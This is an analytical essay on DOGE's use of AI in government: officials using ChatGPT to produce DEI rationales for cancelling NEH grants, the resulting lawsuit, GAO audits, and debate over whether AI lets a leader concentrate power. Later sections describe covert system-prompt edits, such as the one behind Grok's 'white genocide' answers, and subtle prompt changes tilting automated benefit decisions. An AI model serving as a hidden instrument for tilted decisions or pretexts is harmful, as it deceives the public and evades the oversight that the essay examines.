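The case covers less of Salvaggio's argument than the ruling's language might suggest. The plaintiffs had also challenged the closure of NEH programs and the cuts to its staff, but McMahon dismissed those claims in 2025, partly because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to sue over that kind of harm. Her later ruling is therefore only about the grants. She did not decide whether DOGE unlawfully dismantled the agency, which is closer to what Salvaggio means by a coup.

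### Reasons, but no scapegoat

Fox used ChatGPT to generate pretexts. He applied it to the grants in which staff had found no problem and testified that he wanted it to "highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI. He then copied its answers word for word into the spreadsheet McDonald received.

ChatGPT's answers also affected which grants could be saved. McDonald could recommend a few to keep, but Cavanaugh confirmed that none could be related to DEI, so a yes from ChatGPT could deny a project its last chance. The answers also shifted the discussion, so McDonald ended up arguing about whether particular rationales made sense instead of asking why DOGE was cancelling lawful grants at all. This is the change of subject that Salvaggio describes in his first premise, and it did not matter that many of the rationales were absurd. McDonald did not know that a chatbot had written them, because Fox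 had not told him or anyone else at the NEH.

But DOGE did not need ChatGPT to reach its goal. Fox had compiled his list of keywords before the first meeting, and Cavanaugh had proposed taking back the money from all the Biden-era grants before Fox turned to the "N/A" list. McDonald testified that the aim, as he understood it, was to start with "a clean slate". DOGE cancelled most of the roughly 400 grants that nobody had flagged without any DEI rationale, so it would probably have cancelled most of the others without ChatGPT too, with cruder reasons or none. The chatbot mainly saved work by letting two people with no knowledge of the humanities produce, in less than three weeks, hundreds of reasons that looked specific to each grant.

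The evidence that DOGE used AI to shift blame is much weaker. In the letters to grantees, Fox wrote that the NEH was moving its funding in a new direction "in furtherance of the President's agenda". He did not mention ChatGPT, or even DEI. In May 2025 DOGE boasted about the cancellations on X and promised that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". DOGE could not blame AI without telling someone that AI was involved, and at first the government did not tell even the court. The 27 documents it initially handed over as the complete record of the decision included nothing about ChatGPT. The chatbot's role emerged only after the judge ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents.

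Even then, the government's defense relied much less on ChatGPT than on the president. Its lawyers did "not dispute" that DOGE had cancelled grants for their perceived relation to DEI, and said an executive order had required it. Fox also defended ChatGPT's answers under oath, unlike the officials Salvaggio describes, who hide behind a faulty tool. ChatGPT had flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people in Louisiana in 1873, because the event had affected Black civil rights. Asked why that made the film DEI, Fox said, "It's focused on a singular race."

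The chatbot made it easier to hold DOGE responsible. The lawyer Jordan Ascher (2026) notes in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that plaintiffs in constitutional cases rarely find a "smoking gun", but that here the government had put one in writing. An official who rejects applications about Black history after a private conversation may leave no record, whereas Fox left a spreadsheet with a question, an answer and a reason for every grant. The plaintiffs complained that the messaging app Signal had automatically deleted some of the DOGE staff's messages, but McMahon found the surviving record "damning enough".

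Ascher goes too far when he writes that DOGE based its cancellation of all of the more than 1,400 grants on ChatGPT's outputs. Staff had flagged some of them, and nobody had flagged about 400. His practical advice is sounder. He thinks language models could help agencies review research or find weaknesses in a draft rule, if accountable officials can check the results. He concludes that plans to hand decisions to the models "will not work".

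The grantees won in court, but the ruling did not get them their money. Judge McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters and barred it from spending the funds on something else because of the cancellations, but she wrote that nothing in her order required "the immediate payment of grant funds". This was partly because claims for money owed under a government contract generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims. In 2025 the Supreme Court had partly or wholly suspended lower courts' orders in two disputes over cancelled grants for that reason. McMahon distinguished her case by ruling only on whether the cancellations were lawful, but a higher court might not accept that distinction. Grantees who want to enforce payment may have to bring a second lawsuit.

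Many of the projects could not be delayed that long. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, had won $60,000 to write a book about a 1962 temple theft and the international trade in antiquities. According to her complaint, the NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job to write it. Fox cancelled the grant in April 2025, before her year began. McMahon suspended the cancellations later in 2025, again without ordering payment. In May 2026, a week after Kadetsky's grant period ended, McMahon noted that the cancellations were still in effect.

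## Replacing civil servants and concentrating control

At the NEH, the acting chair told Fox and Cavanaugh in writing that some of the grants were harmless. They overruled him, but his email later helped the plaintiffs win in court. An agency run by software might have nobody to write such an email. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders warned of this in The Atlantic on 10 February 2025, the day after Salvaggio published his essay.

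### How software could concentrate power

A president's order has little effect until it changes what officials do. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) calls the civil service "ballast" because career staff are numerous, usually outlast the president and slow abrupt change. Laws leave room for judgement, and in a human agency many thousands of people share that discretion. If AI made the decisions, whoever commanded it would have all the discretion. A president who wants to turn a human agency to a new purpose has to win over or replace its staff, whereas "a single prompt change" could make an automated welfare program favour one group over another. An automated regulator could start or stop investigating a particular company just as quickly.

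Schneier and Sanders concede that the same speed could help a new government do what its voters wanted. But they worry that absolute command over AI agents would make it easier for an authoritarian leader, or one who ignores Congress, to defeat the purpose of a law without repealing it.

Schneier and Sanders mainly describe a stronger president, while Salvaggio mainly describes a stronger technical elite. The two arguments are in tension. If one president can redirect an agency by editing a prompt or swapping one model for another, the next president can reverse the change just as easily, and the engineers who built the system are replaceable. Salvaggio expects the government to become dependent on those engineers. Both arguments could be partly right, because instructions are easy to rewrite while databases and the software around them are hard to move.

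In his June 2025 essay, Salvaggio pointed out that outsiders can examine a change to a system prompt only once they notice it. His example was the edit behind Grok's "white genocide" answers the month before. xAI said the edit violated company policy by directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and promised that nobody could change the prompt again without review. Within days of those answers, Grok also produced Holocaust denial, which xAI blamed on a "programming error".

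One edit to Grok's prompt changed its answers to a great many people, but Salvaggio says outsiders discovered it easily because the xAI employee had made it so clumsily. A prompt that made a benefits system slightly more likely to flag certain applicants would be harder to catch, since no single answer would look strange and few outsiders would see enough answers to find a pattern. Salvaggio gives no example of this happening in government.

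He also argues that any agency relying on a company's model for its decisions hands political power to the people who control that model. Whether it does depends on where the model runs. He cites a WIRED report that DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' emails listing their week's accomplishments, a use that Musk had denied. DOGE had installed the model locally, so Meta could not rewrite its instructions. Meta's training choices would still have influenced the answers, but the officials who ran the model chose its tasks.

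Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute, focus on AI companies. They argue that a few firms dominate AI because they own the computing power, the data and the routes to customers, and that these firms want government contracts to support an expensive product. They say it is "beside the point" whether DOGE's AI worked, or whether DOGE even used it, because talk of AI helped DOGE gain access to data across the government. They note that DOGE cut agencies with tiny budgets while sparing technology companies, including Musk's, that held billions of dollars in federal contracts. The head of the software company Workday called DOGE a "tremendous opportunity" to sell Workday's products to the government.

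Their best evidence about automation is older than DOGE. Michigan spent $47 million on a system to detect benefit fraud, which accused more than 60,000 residents and got 70 percent of its determinations wrong. Software can repeat a mistake on a scale no single official could. But this is evidence that automation harms people, not that anyone used it to take power.

The AI Now account is also hard to test. If AI strengthens the companies whether or not it works or anyone uses it, almost nothing DOGE did could count against the theory. A simpler explanation for DOGE's access to data is that Trump had ordered agency heads to provide it.

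### Would AI do as it is told?

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI would give leaders the control that its critics fear. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they compare AI with markets and bureaucracies because all three make a complicated world manageable by simplifying it. They call such simplifications "coarse-grainings". Examples include prices, census categories and a language model's summary of a thousand documents. Each omits details, and the omissions can help some people at the expense of others.

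Their example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, where standard grades let buyers trade wheat without inspecting every load. Grain elevator owners bought from farmers and mixed good grain with bad until the blend just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the grades looked like a technical matter. An agency that replaces its staff with a language model exchanges a bureaucracy's blind spots for different ones, and the people who lose out may find it just as hard to explain why.

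Farrell and Shalizi agree with Salvaggio that exaggerated beliefs about AI contributed to DOGE. Shortly after the 2024 election, one of them asked a person close to DOGE whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person replied that AGI would arrive in 2026, and the government would then have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. This anecdote concerns one unnamed person, but they also quote Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Shortly before joining the White House, Ball wrote that managers would be able to say "jump" and as many as millions of AI agents would ask "how high?" He noted that Republicans were promoting a unitary executive just as companies were building this technology.

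Such accounts treat an agency as a device for passing orders down. Farrell and Shalizi object that officials spend much of their time choosing between goals that nobody has ranked. The Work Projects Administration, a Depression-era jobs program, had to weigh stimulating the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help. An optimiser needs a number to maximise, so someone must first make the political choice of how much of one goal to give up for the other. Officials also adjust their plans to each other's and to local conditions that their leaders know nothing about.

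A language model may also answer the same policy question differently depending on its wording, so officials with their own agendas could phrase questions to get the answers they want. Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using these models will be harder to control than either critics or supporters expect.

This is a good reason to doubt that a president could run the whole government from a prompt, but it is less reassuring about the cases that worry Schneier and Sanders. A leader who wants a regulator to leave one company alone does not need a model that can balance competing goals. At the NEH, ChatGPT produced absurd results when it applied an undefined term, and DOGE cancelled the grants anyway. Officials also can't manipulate a model's answers once they have lost their jobs.

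A model could still serve a leader even if there is no correct trade-off. Farrell and Shalizi show that there is no neutral answer, but a leader who wants more power isn't looking for one. Human officials can't calculate the right balance either, so they use their judgement and often guess what their superiors would prefer. A model can also guess what a leader would prefer.

They are more persuasive about causes. They say that speculation about AGI alone cannot explain the attack on the bureaucracy. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, a post in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell doubts that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, has been reading the online manifestos that influenced some technologists. Vought had long wanted a smaller government and did not need AI to pursue it. During the government shutdown that began in October 2025, months after Musk had left, he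 attempted mass layoffs at several agencies until the courts blocked them, according to Michigan Public's *The DOGE mindset is still central to the Trump administration's agenda* (2025).

### What more capable AI changes

In February 2025 Salvaggio dismissed the technology as "word prediction". Language models still generate text piece by piece, but the phrase is now a poor guide to their abilities, which include writing large programs and solving hard mathematical problems. The claim by Brennan and colleagues that AI tools "have not improved in their capabilities" is even more outdated.

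Salvaggio's premise that the AI does not have to work still holds, because a better model is a more convincing excuse. But better models also make some of the promises true. An official who said in early 2025 that software could do a caseworker's job was mostly bluffing. If software can do the job, whether it should is a legitimate question about public services, and an official who asks it may not be raising it as a distraction.

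AI has improved unevenly, though. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, and some government work, such as calculating a pension, can be checked in a similar way. Other decisions have no definitive answer to check against, such as whether an injured person can still work or whether a history book deserves public money. Manipulation would be hardest to detect in these decisions, because it is hard to show that someone tilted an answer when nobody can show that the answer is wrong.

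Kapoor and colleagues also expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities do. That would normally give a government time to adapt. But an agency's staff and procedures are part of what slows it down, and a president can remove some of them. Slow adoption is therefore a weaker safeguard against a government that is trying to remove these obstacles than against one that is only buying new software.

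The worry that Schneier and Sanders raised grows as models become more capable. A model that can handle a case from start to finish needs fewer people to correct it, so fewer people could notice or resist a new instruction. A better model is also more likely to understand a vague order as its operator meant it, which weakens Farrell and Shalizi's bet. Developers can train a model to refuse unlawful requests, but an administration that disliked the refusals could look for another model.

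### What happened to the work

There is little sign that AI took over the jobs that DOGE cut. The Department of Health and Human Services cut nearly 21,000 employees in 2025 and planned a year later to hire 12,000, according to FedScoop's *No plans for a DOGE after-action report, Russell Vought says* (2026). The new jobs may differ from the old ones, but the department would hardly need so many people if software had replaced the employees it cut. In *What did DOGE accomplish?*, the conservative Washington Examiner says that the government reversed many of DOGE's staff cuts, partly because of a public backlash.

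Elsewhere, work went undone or took longer. Brennan and colleagues report that after DOGE cut 12 percent of the Social Security Administration's workforce, the agency's website crashed and callers waited on hold for more than four hours. Moynihan cites an inspector general's finding that cuts at the Internal Revenue Service reduced the tax collected from wealthy tax evaders.

Schneier and Sanders returned to the subject a few months after Musk left, in *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government*, and found few successful examples of automation. This was their judgement, not a count, and it is now about a year old. The most ambitious plan they describe is an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool", which DOGE intended to use to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Using it on that scale would come much closer to automated government than GSAi did, but the plan does not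 show how far officials followed the tool.

An agency's use of AI is not itself a sign of a takeover. The Biden administration disclosed more than 2,000 AI applications in development, including tools to assess disaster damage and find fraudulent medical bills. DOGE's power came mostly from firing people, getting into agency computer systems and having the president's support. Schneier and Sanders may be right that an automated agency would be easy to redirect, but DOGE did not automate an agency, so its record does not test the idea.

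The cuts fit Salvaggio's second premise better, since the staff left before any software could replace them, and hiring new people does not restore the lost knowledge. But the cuts don't show that promises about AI were the reason for removing the staff. Vought's later layoffs suggest that many of them would have lost their jobs anyway.

### Savings and missing records

DOGE published its claimed savings on a web page called the Wall of Receipts. In July 2026 the total was still $215 billion, including $110 billion from cancelled contracts, grants and leases. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) examined the $110 billion and could not verify how DOGE had calculated 96 percent of the savings from grants. For most of the savings on contracts, DOGE had not followed its own stated method. It claimed $1.7 billion from a contract for computer services at military hospitals and clinics, though nobody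 had cancelled or reduced the contract. Of the 264 leases on the page, 108 were already on their way to termination before DOGE existed. The total is therefore unreliable, though GAO did find potential savings in some of the contracts it reviewed.

Federal commitments on contracts, grants and leases rose from $1.97 trillion in fiscal 2024 to $2.04 trillion in fiscal 2025, although nearly four months of fiscal 2025 had passed before DOGE began. *Why Did DOGE Exist?* (Noah, 2026) reports that total federal spending then grew by 6 percent in fiscal 2026, to $7.4 trillion, and the deficit by 12 percent. DOGE may still have saved some money, since spending might have risen faster without it, but it came nowhere near the $2 trillion cut that Musk had set out to make.

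Brennan and colleagues argue that the poor results show efficiency was never the goal. But a group that sincerely wanted to save money and was bad at it would have produced much the same results.

In June 2026 the Republican chairman of a House subcommittee asked Vought whether the White House would document what DOGE had achieved. Vought said there were "no plans" for a closing report, but offered to give lawmakers an assessment. He also said Congress had passed many of DOGE's reductions itself, through its ordinary spending bills and a package cancelling funds it had approved earlier. To the extent that this is true, it counts against Salvaggio's fifth premise, because Congress voted on those cuts, even if it was following the president's lead.

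GAO also had trouble finding out who had worked for DOGE and on what terms. GAO's *DOGE Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities* (2026), the source of the count of 206 people, includes details from nine agencies on 64 of them. Only 38 of the 64 had filed financial disclosures with those agencies, though some of the others should have filed with the agencies that had lent them. Defense One (2026) reports that GAO could not establish the type of appointment held by more than 150 of the 206. It also reports that Musk's companies received billions of dollars in federal contracts while he was in government. GAO sent two letters seeking information from Musk, one to him at Tesla's headquarters and one to a policy adviser at the company's Washington office. Someone signed for both, but GAO received no reply.

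The most serious allegation about data concerns the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. In April 2025 Dan Berulis, an IT employee there, told Congress that DOGE staff had unlawfully entered its case files in March, and that foreign actors might have stolen data as a result. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) covers only 16 April to 25 July 2025, because the board's inspector general was investigating the earlier events. In that period, two DOGE staff members had accounts but never signed in or collected their laptops. The board deleted the accounts in August 2025, so GAO could not verify how much access they had given.

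According to GAO, the board deleted the accounts, but the auditors could still check the sign-in logs. Some reports overstate this finding. Moynihan writes that DOGE eliminated the records needed to check whether it had accessed sensitive systems, and a WIRED story excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) says the records of what DOGE staff had viewed were gone. But the audit doesn't clear DOGE. Berulis's lawyers told the news site Nextgov/FCW, in remarks carried by Government Executive (2026), that the audit has no bearing on what he says he saw before mid-April. GAO is also conducting a larger investigation into DOGE's access to data, and Daily Herald's *Agencies won’t hand over records for an investigation* reports that agencies have tried to avoid giving GAO their records.

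### What remained, and what AI could do instead

Salvaggio expected the concentration of power to outlast Musk. In June 2025 he pointed to the data company Palantir, which had won $113 million in contracts and agreed to integrate Grok into its platform. That sum is about one seven-thousandth of what the government committed to contracts that fiscal year. A small contract to combine databases can still matter a great deal, but Palantir had been selling software to the government for years before DOGE, so these contracts are weak evidence of a new ruling elite.

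DOGE's staff are better evidence. At least 128 of the 206 had left their posts in the Executive Office by the end of January 2026, but some former staff moved to other agencies. Moynihan reports that a young engineer known as "Big Balls" is still in government, adding AI to public services, and that the head of the federal personnel office wants to hire more people like him. In April 2026 a director at the DOGE Service told FedScoop that it had about 90 employees across many agencies and was growing. Noah accuses DOGE's staff of wanting a share of federal spending for themselves. Wanting government contracts would make them opportunists, but it wouldn't show that they controlled the state.

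Other critics of DOGE want the government to use more AI, but for different purposes. Farrell distinguishes reformers who want officials to obey the people at the top from those who want to give officials more freedom to solve the problems in front of them. Gordon and Kleiman (2025), in *DOGE Is Using AI To Centralize Government Power*, also want to give the public more control. In the Dorchester area of Boston, residents are using AI to connect years of community meeting transcripts with data on local crime, and they will own the resulting chatbot.

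Schneier and Sanders likewise concluded that DOGE's failures are not a reason to reject AI in government. They suggest that it could translate public services into more languages, or do a first review of the documents in disability claims. About 30,000 Americans a year die waiting for a decision on such claims. This is consistent with their earlier warning, because when AI prepares a file for an official, that official can still object to a bad instruction.

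They also want agencies to disclose how they use AI, as Canada's do, and independent inspectors to enforce the rules. An inspector who could compare a model's current instructions with the published ones would make the secret prompt change that Salvaggio describes much harder. By the time they wrote this, the Trump administration had already fired independent inspectors general.
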